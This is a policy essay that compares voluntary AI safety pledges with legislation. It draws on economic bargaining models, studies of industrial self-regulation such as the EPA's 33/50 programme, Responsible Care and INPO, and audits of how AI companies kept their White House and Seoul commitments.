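When a unit of safety costs the same under a pledge as under the law, the public loses whatever the firm saves. Both can gain if the firm knows a cheaper way to get the same safety, as in the pledge of 30 units. For example, a developer might know which few tests catch most dangerous behaviour, while a statute would require it to run them all.

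Fleckinger and Glachant identify two other ways for both sides to gain. First, an agreement gives the firm certainty. Clean-up usually gets more expensive per unit as a firm does more of it, so a firm may prefer cleaning up 30 units for certain to facing a 30% chance of having to clean up 100. Second, the government saves the time and staff it would have spent on getting the law passed.

The firm in the last row needn't have planned to cheat. Perhaps nobody checked, and it needed the money elsewhere. The public loses because legislators relaxed as if the firm would deliver in full. If the chance of a law had stayed at 30%, the public would have had 33.5 units even with the firm's feeble effort, slightly more than with no pledge.

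The example also assumes that half-measures have some value, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny for superintelligence. If only the full law prevents the catastrophe, the public should ignore the units that the pledge delivers and consider only the law's chance of passing, which has dropped from 30% to 10%. Every pledge in the table is then a bad deal for the public.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

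Governments can rarely take a company to court for breaking a voluntary agreement. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, builds this into a model. If the firm breaks its promise, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and that takes time. The firm keeps its promise only if

cost of keeping it ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying against it)

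The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the firm gives to later costs relative to costs today. Suppose the law and the lobbying would together cost 100, and δ is 0.8. The firm will keep a promise that costs 75 and break one that costs 85. But it will sign either, because even a promise it means to break delays the law. In Glachant's model the polluter is willing to sign any agreement, so the regulator can't infer from its signature whether it will comply. The regulator also doesn't know the firm's δ, so it may have to ask for less to make compliance more likely.

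Lobbying has two opposite effects in this model. If legislators give in to lobbyists, they pass a weak law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But the law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening the law weakens the punishment. Glachant concludes in the 2007 published version, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side heavily discounts the future. In his 2004 draft, he had found that a patient polluter favoured agreements when lobbying was weak, and that the reverse held when it was strong. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on the model's setup.

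Frontier AI developers are probably not patient in this sense. A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the industry has little reason to fear a law that takes effect in the third year.

### Pledges made to forestall a law

A regulator who did the calculation would reject the pledge of 20 units for 20. But a company can publish a pledge without anyone's agreement, and it may do so to make a law less likely.

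*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this tactic. Consumers can push for regulation, but organising costs them something. Suppose a campaign would cost them 10 and win a law worth 30, for a net gain of 20. If the company voluntarily delivers 21, they do better by not campaigning. The company pays 21 instead of 30, and both sides gain because nobody has to pay for the campaign. If a campaign would cost more than 30, consumers wouldn't start one, and the company would have no political reason to offer anything. Using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms released less toxic waste when the threat grew.

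The consumers gain only if they judge the pledge correctly. If they expect 21 units and get 5, they have gained nothing by not campaigning. So while there is still time to campaign, someone has to check what companies deliver.

In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm moves first and may clean up a little on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if that fails, decides how hard to push the legislature for a law. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one.

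If the regulator is going to negotiate, the firm's early effort harms the public, because it weakens the threat behind the negotiation and so leads to a worse final agreement. If the regulator can only legislate, the early effort helps the public. The regulator then pushes less only because less remains to be fixed, and it saves some effort. The worked example gives a worse result for the public because it leaves out that saving and lets the chance of a law fall whether or not a sensible official would allow it.

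Fleckinger and Glachant conclude from this that a regulator with little bargaining power would do better if something prevented it from making voluntary agreements at all, which is close to a formal argument against negotiating. A firm does nothing beforehand if it expects to win the negotiation, but if it faces only the legislature, it always does something to make a law less likely. A strong regulator should keep the option of negotiating. A ban on agreements by a weak regulator would have to be binding and imposed from outside, because even a weak regulator prefers a deal when the time comes to negotiate.

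The conclusion depends on officials being able to affect whether a law passes. If they can affect only how strict it is, the firm's early effort makes no difference to the public. Fleckinger and Glachant expect their main results to hold when officials can do both, which is probably the more realistic case.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, presents a model in which a voluntary agreement may be a weak tool that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Because they then have little to threaten with, governments offer modest technical help and good publicity instead. Such an agreement is better than nothing, but it is unlikely to achieve much.

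### Free riding and the prisoner's dilemma

With several firms, each can hope that the others' promises will satisfy the legislature. Segerson and Miceli find that this free riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint target or face an emissions tax, and find that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part. A firm might stay in, for example, if leaving would trigger the tax for every firm, including itself. The firms that stay out then avoid the tax without helping to meet the target.

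AI developers also compete with one another, so a hold-out may gain customers as well as avoid costs. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this as a race between two teams for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions saves their cost and moves faster than a careful team, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained.

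For one set of figures used by Han and colleagues, in which careless teams move one and a half times as fast and face a 60% risk of disaster, their formulas give each team these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team is careless | 61 | 31 |

A team does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both teams cut corners and get a payoff of 31 each. If both were careful, they would get 51 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford described, and it explains how a developer could sincerely want the whole industry to slow down but still refuse to slow down alone.

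The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. With the same speeds, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, the teams learn to be careful without outside help. Han and colleagues want a policy that makes teams careful between those two levels without discouraging risk-taking below them. Punishing all careless teams can fail to do this because the regulator usually doesn't know how large the risk is.

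Their alternative is to let the two teams agree to be careful. If a team signs and then cuts corners, its partner or an outside institution slows it down as a punishment. A team that openly refuses to sign can take risks without penalty. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the risk is low, the players mostly refuse to sign and take risks. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy is to sign, keep the promise, punish cheats, and take risks against anyone who refuses to sign. Some cheats survive if punishing them harms the punisher nearly as much as it harms them. A later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), again reports that penalties for broken promises sharply reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma range without the over-regulation that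 penalties for everyone cause.

This result gives little support to the White House promises, because only the signing is voluntary in Han and colleagues' model. Once signed, the agreement is binding and teams that break it face a penalty, which makes it more like a contract. Hold-outs also gain little from other teams' restraint, because signatories are careful only with partners who have signed. Among real developers, that rule would let a single refusal release everyone else, and the conditional pause that protesters want has the same weakness.

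A bigger problem is the model's assumption that in a disaster the careless team loses its own gains and nobody else is harmed. This is why carelessness can be good for the group in the model when the risk of disaster is 30%. The assumption may be reasonable if "disaster" means a failed product, but it makes no sense for a pandemic started with an AI model's help. Adding the harm to outsiders would shrink the range in which risk-taking is desirable, perhaps to nothing, and would weaken the case for letting teams opt out.

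### When a weak rule is worse than none

Negotiated rules tend to be modest. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a modest rule could do harm, although people usually assume it does at least a little good. In the paper's economic model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and a second adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. The first company decides how much to invest in performance and in safety. The second then adds to both, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

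Suppose, again with invented figures, that without regulation the finished product would reach a safety level of 10, with 6 from the developer and 4 from the specialist. A new rule requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this standard however much the developer contributes, so it cuts its contribution to 4 and leaves the specialist to supply 5. The product complies with the rule, but its safety level has fallen from 10 to 9.

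Laufer and colleagues prove that some rules backfire in this way across a broad class of cases, in which costs are quadratic and the market already rewards some investment in both safety and performance. This happens only when the legal minimum is at or below the level that the companies would have reached anyway. A rule can backfire if it applies to the specialist alone or to both companies, but not if it applies only to the general developer.

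They also find that suitably strong rules for both companies can make the product safer and leave both companies better off. Without a rule, each company holds back because the other may free-ride on its effort. The rule assures each that the other will contribute. In this model, a company could sincerely welcome a strict rule as long as it also bound its partner, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat a lab head's agreement as a sign that a plan is too weak.

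The model covers a developer and its customer, however, so it does little to explain races between rival developers. It also reduces safety to a single number. It is most useful as a warning to negotiators who are tempted to leave frontier developers alone in exchange for a low standard for companies that use AI.

### How likely is the law?

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who think that voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong regulatory threat. Most of the pollution models support this view, but an official can't use them to work out how strong the threat is in a particular case. Segerson and Miceli assume a probability. Fleckinger and Glachant make it depend on the regulator's effort, and Maxwell and colleagues on whether consumers organise. Anyone applying these models to a real AI bill has to get the probability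 from elsewhere, and quite small errors in it can change the answer.

The best pledge in the worked example gives the public 30 units, takes 20 from the firm, and cuts the chance of a law to 10%. The firm gains only if the original chance was above 28%, and the public only if it was below 37%. If the original chance was 50%, the pledge leaves the public 13 units worse off. If it was 20%, the firm would lose 8 units by making the pledge, so it has no reason to do so. Both sides gain only within a range of nine percentage points, and few people who follow legislation would claim to know a bill's chances that precisely.

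The size of the drop also matters. If the pledge lowers the chance only from 30% to 20%, the firm expects to pay 36 and would have done better to say nothing. No one can observe this drop directly either, since a bill either passes or fails, and nobody sees what would have happened without the pledge.

The firm also acts on its own estimate of the chance that a law will pass, which may differ from the government's. If officials think the chance is 30% and the firm thinks it is 10%, officials will hold out for more than the firm is willing to give, and each may think the other is bargaining in bad faith. Officials can't easily correct the firm's estimate, because they have an incentive to exaggerate the threat and companies know this.

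A pledge might make a law more likely, although the worked example assumes the opposite. Suppose the pledge of 20 units gives legislators a text to copy, and the chance of a law rises from 30% to 40%. The public then expects to receive 52 units, and the firm expects to pay 52. A firm that foresaw this would not make the pledge, yet AI developers published safety policies that states later turned into legal duties. They may have had other reasons to publish, misjudged the politics, or seen that a law copied from their own practices would cost them far less than the 100 units assumed in the worked example.

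## What studies of other industries found

Governments have made voluntary deals with chemical companies, carmakers and food manufacturers for decades, and researchers have measured the results of some of them. If pollution fell after companies promised to cut it, it may have been falling anyway, so the better studies compare companies that joined a scheme with similar companies that stayed out. They also try to account for companies choosing whether to join.

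### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to chief executives, starting with those of the 600 biggest emitters, to ask for help in cutting national releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted releases to be 33% below their 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed, and they received certificates and good publicity. No company had to accept a target of its own, and none faced a penalty for dropping out (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). The EPA said participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that inspectors would treat a company the same way whether it joined or refused (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008).

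The country reached the 50% goal of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program for cutting toxic chemical releases a year early. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical companies and found that taking part reduced releases, even after allowing for the kind of company that joined. Companies wanted public recognition and hoped to avoid some of the cost of lawsuits and future regulation. A 2006 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran was less encouraging, finding reductions in some industries and none in others.

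Part of the disagreement comes from two of the 17 chemicals. Both damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out by 1996 under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty. Bi and Khanna (2008) report in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* that releases of these two fell by 86%, compared with 40% for the others. A study that counts all 17 may credit the programme with cuts that the treaty required, so Gamper-Rabindran left the two out. The 1988 baseline causes a similar problem, because a company could join in 1991 and take credit for cuts it had already made. Bi and Khanna cite a 2007 paper in which the effect found by Khanna and Damon disappeared when the analysis allowed for those earlier cuts and the general trend.

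Researchers also disagreed about who had participated. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant if one of its plants joined. Bi and Khanna used plant-level records and found that only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by participating companies had joined. Those plants reduced their releases at an annual rate 35% higher than the rest. Nearly all of the difference came from plants that joined in the first year, and later joiners did no better than plants that never joined. Their published paper, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), again found that participating plants cut releases faster, and that the effect was weaker in company-level data.

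Vidovic and Khanna (Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna of the other papers) used similar records but got a different result. They studied 2,034 plants, all owned by companies that had joined, and found that plants with their own commitments did no better than sister plants without them. Both results could be right, because a parent company got the same certificate whichever plant made the cuts, so an individual plant's promise may have meant little even if the programme influenced the company as a whole. The programme probably sped up cuts among the first companies to join, but the size of the effect is still in dispute.

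The promises were voluntary, but a law had required plants to report their toxic releases to a public register since 1987. Researchers could not have had this argument without those reports.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, had fewer safeguards. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a bad company could damage the reputation of a good one.

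Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Members polluted more than non-members at the start and improved more slowly. A second test, which depended on companies that joined or left during the period, found no statistically significant difference. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years, so looking only at members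 would have made membership seem effective.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the second test was too weak because few plants had changed status and the data on output were poor. (A plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.) They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and dealt with self-selection differently. If a strict regulator in New Jersey pushes a company towards joining, the company's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar non-members helps to isolate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of their analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their size, while the average plant was improving by 6% a year.

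*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found, however, that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, a scheme without penalties can still help companies avoid harms they already have good reason to fear.

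The industry later tightened the scheme. Its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to run a security programme with outside verification.

### Carmakers and food companies

Responsible Care had no numerical targets, but a scheme for carmakers in Europe did. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, down from about 185 in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar promises for 2009. The Commission monitored progress and had warned that it might legislate if the industry fell short. But the scheme set no targets for individual carmakers and no fines for missing the average.

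In 2008 the average new car in the EU still emitted about 154 grams. The next year, the EU passed a regulation that gave each manufacturer a target, equivalent to 130 grams across the industry by 2015, with fines for exceeding it. The industry met the 130-gram target in 2013. Average emissions fell by about 2.4 grams a year under the promise and by more than 5 grams a year over the next five years.

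This comparison has no control group, and recession, fuel prices and car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars. A worse problem is that the figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than the tests indicated in 2001 and about 40% more by 2015. A good part of the measured improvement therefore did not occur on the road. Fines gave carmakers a stronger reason to improve their test results, but not necessarily to make cleaner cars.

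The British government's Public Health Responsibility Deal, launched in 2011, was looser. Companies chose from a list of pledges on areas such as food and alcohol, then reported their own progress. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign up to the alcohol pledges. Cécile Knai, Mark Petticrew and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reviewed the companies' plans and progress reports, and judged that most of the promised actions were already under way or would probably have happened anyway.

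Salt gives the best numerical test because England already had a salt programme, which let Laverty and colleagues (2019) compare the trends before and after the Deal began. From 2003 to 2010, average daily intake fell each year by 0.20 grams for men and 0.12 grams for women. After the Deal began, the annual falls shrank to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women. The researchers estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2017. Food companies may have made the easiest cuts first, which would explain some of the slowdown.

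The earlier salt programme was also voluntary. The Food Standards Agency had set targets for each type of food and publicly tracked companies' progress. So this is evidence that a firmly run voluntary scheme can work better than a loosely run one, but not much evidence about whether the government should have passed a law.

### Nuclear operators

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect members' plants, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with other members'. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

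King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition among them. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. INPO twice showed the Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown.

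The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's failure to cut pollution. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is typical of concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a scheme at once. The Commission also tightened its own requirements after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of those requirements from INPO's. An agreement signed by every frontier AI developer would be equally hard to evaluate.

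### Bargaining over the text of a rule

All these schemes were voluntary. Governments can also negotiate the text of a binding rule, and American agencies have a procedure for this called negotiated rulemaking. The agency meets companies, campaigners and other affected groups and tries to agree on a draft before it formally proposes the rule. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits.

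Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces lawsuits in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). The EPA's negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3.0 years for its other rules. Half of its 12 negotiated rules were challenged in court, compared with about 26% of its significant rules overall. He argued that negotiation creates new disputes, such as over who gets to take part and whether the final text matches the deal.

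Philip Harter, who helped develop the procedure, replied that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and that the lawsuits against negotiated rules were mostly minor. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, and a sample of 12 is small. But Harter's reply doesn't show that negotiation saves as much time as originally promised. The case for the procedure is stronger on other grounds. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed participants in EPA rulemakings and found that those who had negotiated learned more and were more satisfied with the result. An official who negotiates a rule with AI developers might reasonably hope for better information, but can't count on finishing sooner or avoiding lawsuits.

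### What the better schemes had

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King lists features of effective schemes: an outside threat to discipline members, clear and impartial checks (often by third parties), and a forum for changing the rules as the scheme develops. The cases above suggest others, including measurable targets for each company, penalties, a small membership and a shared reputation.

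| Scheme | Target | Who checked | Consequence of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | National total only | Anyone, from a legally required register | None | Disputed; early joiners probably cut faster |
| Responsible Care, before outside checks | No set amount | Members themselves | Peer pressure | No cut in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| European carmakers' promise | Average across the industry | European Commission, from laboratory tests | Threat of a law | Target missed |
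| Responsibility Deal | Varied by pledge | Members themselves | None | Mostly existing plans; salt reduction slowed |
| INPO | Standards for each plant | Industry inspectors | Peer pressure and possible referral to the regulator | Probably successful; no comparison group |

Five schemes are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as INPO had nearly all the features. The carmakers' scheme had a measurable target, few members, outside monitoring and a government threat to legislate, but the carmakers still missed the target. In the bargaining models, a threat should help, but this threat was years away and the law would apply to the whole industry. A carmaker that cut its emissions quickly could still face a law because its rivals were slow.

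A shared reputation can also work against safety. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. Membership may even help poor performers, since outsiders can no longer tell them from the good ones. That is consistent with their finding that dirtier companies were more likely to join.

### Lessons from security rules

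*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, looks for lessons in American rules that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government data. It concludes that such a regime needs a capable body to run it, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When any of these is weak, fewer companies comply.

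The studies' best evidence concerns companies that certify themselves. Hospitals and insurers at first assessed their own compliance with federal rules on health data. When the health department began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some had not set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work. These companies were breaking binding requirements, so there is little reason to put more trust in AI developers that grade themselves against their own voluntary policies.

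Electricity companies set up a voluntary reliability council after a blackout in 1965 left more than 30 million people without power. Some companies didn't fully follow its standards, and one careless member could bring down the network for everyone, so the council asked for legal powers to make the standards binding. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

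External rules and checks also had failures. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while reported breaches rose. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its authority to enforce security standards at those plants expired in 2023. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses.

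Mitch and colleagues apply these lessons to four options for AI. They expect mandatory federal standards to give the most security and impose the greatest burden. They rate a scheme tied to government contracts lower on security, because a developer could avoid it by not selling to the government. An industry certification body would probably need lenient standards to attract members, though companies that helped write the standards might follow them more willingly. They rate pure self-regulation lowest on security. These ratings are judgements, because too little data on companies' actual security was public to show which kind of regime protects best.

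### How well the comparison fits AI

One condition for success is a very small number of companies, which frontier AI clearly meets. An inspector could know each developer well, which is impossible for a health department that oversees more than a million organisations. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, whereas nuclear operators were mostly utilities with their own territories and could help one another without losing customers.

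Frontier AI developers only partly share a reputation. A serious nuclear accident anywhere threatened every operator's future, whereas rival AI developers could keep selling their models while Anthropic's two models were off the market in June 2026. A very large AI disaster would probably hurt the whole industry, but after a smaller one customers might switch to another developer.

The government's threat against AI developers is also less tied to safety standards than its threat against nuclear operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could suspend a reactor's licence if its operator broke the rules. No American agency licenses frontier models, and a developer can't avoid an export directive like the one against Anthropic merely by keeping its safety promises.

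Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. The EPA could add up pounds of each chemical and weight them by toxicity, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is. Security is easier to check because an auditor can see who has access to model weights and how staff log in, so RAND's lessons apply best there, but Mitch and colleagues describe the technical standards for AI security as underdeveloped. Tests of a model's behaviour could fail as the carmakers' laboratory tests did if developers have strong reasons to pass an imperfect test.

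One finding does favour asking for promises early. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, an article in Resources magazine, found no solid evidence that voluntary action produces fundamental improvements. But it suggests that larger gains may be available cheaply when an area is new and little studied, as toxic pollution was around 1990. AI safety is also new and little studied, and developers may well have inexpensive precautions left to take.

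Officials would have to find out quickly whether those precautions were working, because developers replace their leading models within months. Khanna and Damon published their study of 33/50 eight years after the programme began, and researchers were still arguing about it in 2012. King and Lenox published their finding that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution eleven years after that programme began. The electricity industry took forty years to move from voluntary standards to enforceable ones. A study of AI precautions that took as long would describe models that had already been replaced.

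The delay matters more when the harm is permanent. When the carmakers missed their target, the EU could still pass a law, though the delay meant ten years of higher emissions. Responsible Care, INPO and the electricity council all began after disasters, but Wildeford fears that a first AI disaster may leave nobody to regulate afterwards. If thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, no later rule can recover every copy.

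## What audits of AI developers' promises have found

Nobody keeps a public register of how AI developers carry out their safety promises, like the one that let researchers study the 33/50 programme. Auditors have worked mainly from what the companies choose to publish, so the audit results are easy to misread.

### The eight White House promises

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Meta, Inflection, and the four whose heads had met Vice President Harris in May, namely Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. That day's fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also announced that the administration was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies therefore signed under a legislative threat, though a vague one. They promised to:

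- test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking;
- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff;
- make it easy for outsiders to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a picture or recording;
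- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what people should use them for;
- put a priority on research into harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI to work on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, among them Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Read strictly, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than those then on the market, such as GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

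### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government asked AI developers for access to their models. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement didn't specify how much access testers would get or how long they would have, and it gave them no power to delay a release.

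Developers were slow to keep this promise. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given Britain's new AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was hard to arrange. Two months later Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By the end of the year the British institute and its American counterpart had jointly published results from pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. An auditor would have found most of the companies breaking the promise in April, but two of them keeping it by December. A testing institute can at least confirm whether a developer has kept this promise, because it knows whether it has received a model.

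At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to assess its models for severe risks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. They were to publish all this in safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

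The Seoul text goes much further than the White House promises because it commits a company to stop in some circumstances, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

### Scoring 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough audit of the 2023 promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. They scored each of the 16 signatories 1 or 0 on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

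OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average score was about 53%.

Wang and colleagues scored the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, by asking whether the company named such a team and whether its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google did so because it includes trust and safety assessments in its launch preparations. Adobe had written about an AI ethics engineering team it set up four years earlier, but got a 0 because it had published no clear evidence that the team had any power. A company with a powerful team that it never writes about would get the same score as a company with no team.

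Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them. They awarded about half the points, so random guesses would have matched about half the time. The whole group then discussed the disputed scores until they agreed. A difference of one or two points between companies probably means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is 21 points.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Self-selection may explain the gap, as with the chemical companies that joined voluntary programmes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. But Inflection, which signed in July, scored only 37%.

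Companies did best at reporting what they would have wanted to report anyway. All 16 described what their models could do, which is useful for marketing. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations, according to the detailed scores in the preprint by Wang and colleagues.

Some points took little or no effort to get. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for pictures and sound, and companies whose models produce only text got all four automatically. Cohere got as many points this way as Apple got in total. All 16 companies also got the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they received for signing access agreements.

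### Model weights

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (One passage in the published paper gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.) Under this commitment, a company should store its weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. Anthropic was the only company that publicly described such a programme.

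A zero here has at least three possible explanations. The company may have neglected its security. It may have good security but not describe it publicly, since details could help a thief. Or the promise may barely apply to it, since some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. Wang and colleagues partly accept the second explanation, but they note that for each of the three parts, at least one company had published something. They also criticise the White House for giving nearly the same text to companies in very different businesses.

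So the 17% is not an estimate of how many companies protect their weights. An official who read it that way might push for rules that companies already follow, or overlook a company that is careless. To find out which companies are careless, someone has to inspect them, as the Pentagon's auditors did with its contractors.

### Promises that are hard to break

A critic could show that a company had broken its promise on trust and safety teams only by proving that it had not "generally" empowered them. Companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information, which a company arguably does by sending someone to a meeting. Wang and colleagues questioned whether promises this general mean anything.

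Vague wording also lets careful people reach opposite verdicts. Companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, usually through bug bounties, which pay people for finding security holes. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the promises, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI had failed to keep this one because its bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using documents up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks on it. OpenAI's programme may have changed in between, but the promise's wording allows both readings. Stein-Perlman thought that a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies". The programmes run by Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are among the flaws that matter most for safety.

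More precise wording makes a promise easier to check. In the White House text, companies promise to give significant attention to whether a model can copy itself. Transformer could therefore ask Meta about this directly, and Meta replied that it didn't test for self-replication specifically but did test for related hacking abilities.

Companies also judge their own compliance generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this because they took sharing to mean something beyond publication. They want future promises to state what would count as fulfilment and to require a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its promises and what it has done about each.

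### Silence and publication

A company can score low on a practice it follows if it hasn't published evidence of it. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon used outside experts to test its models, and gave it a 0. A few weeks after their cut-off date, Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, wrote in an email that the company had worked with other firms on ways to test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. Amazon might have earned the point if it had published this in time. But the email is the company's own account, and outsiders can't tell from it how good the tests were.

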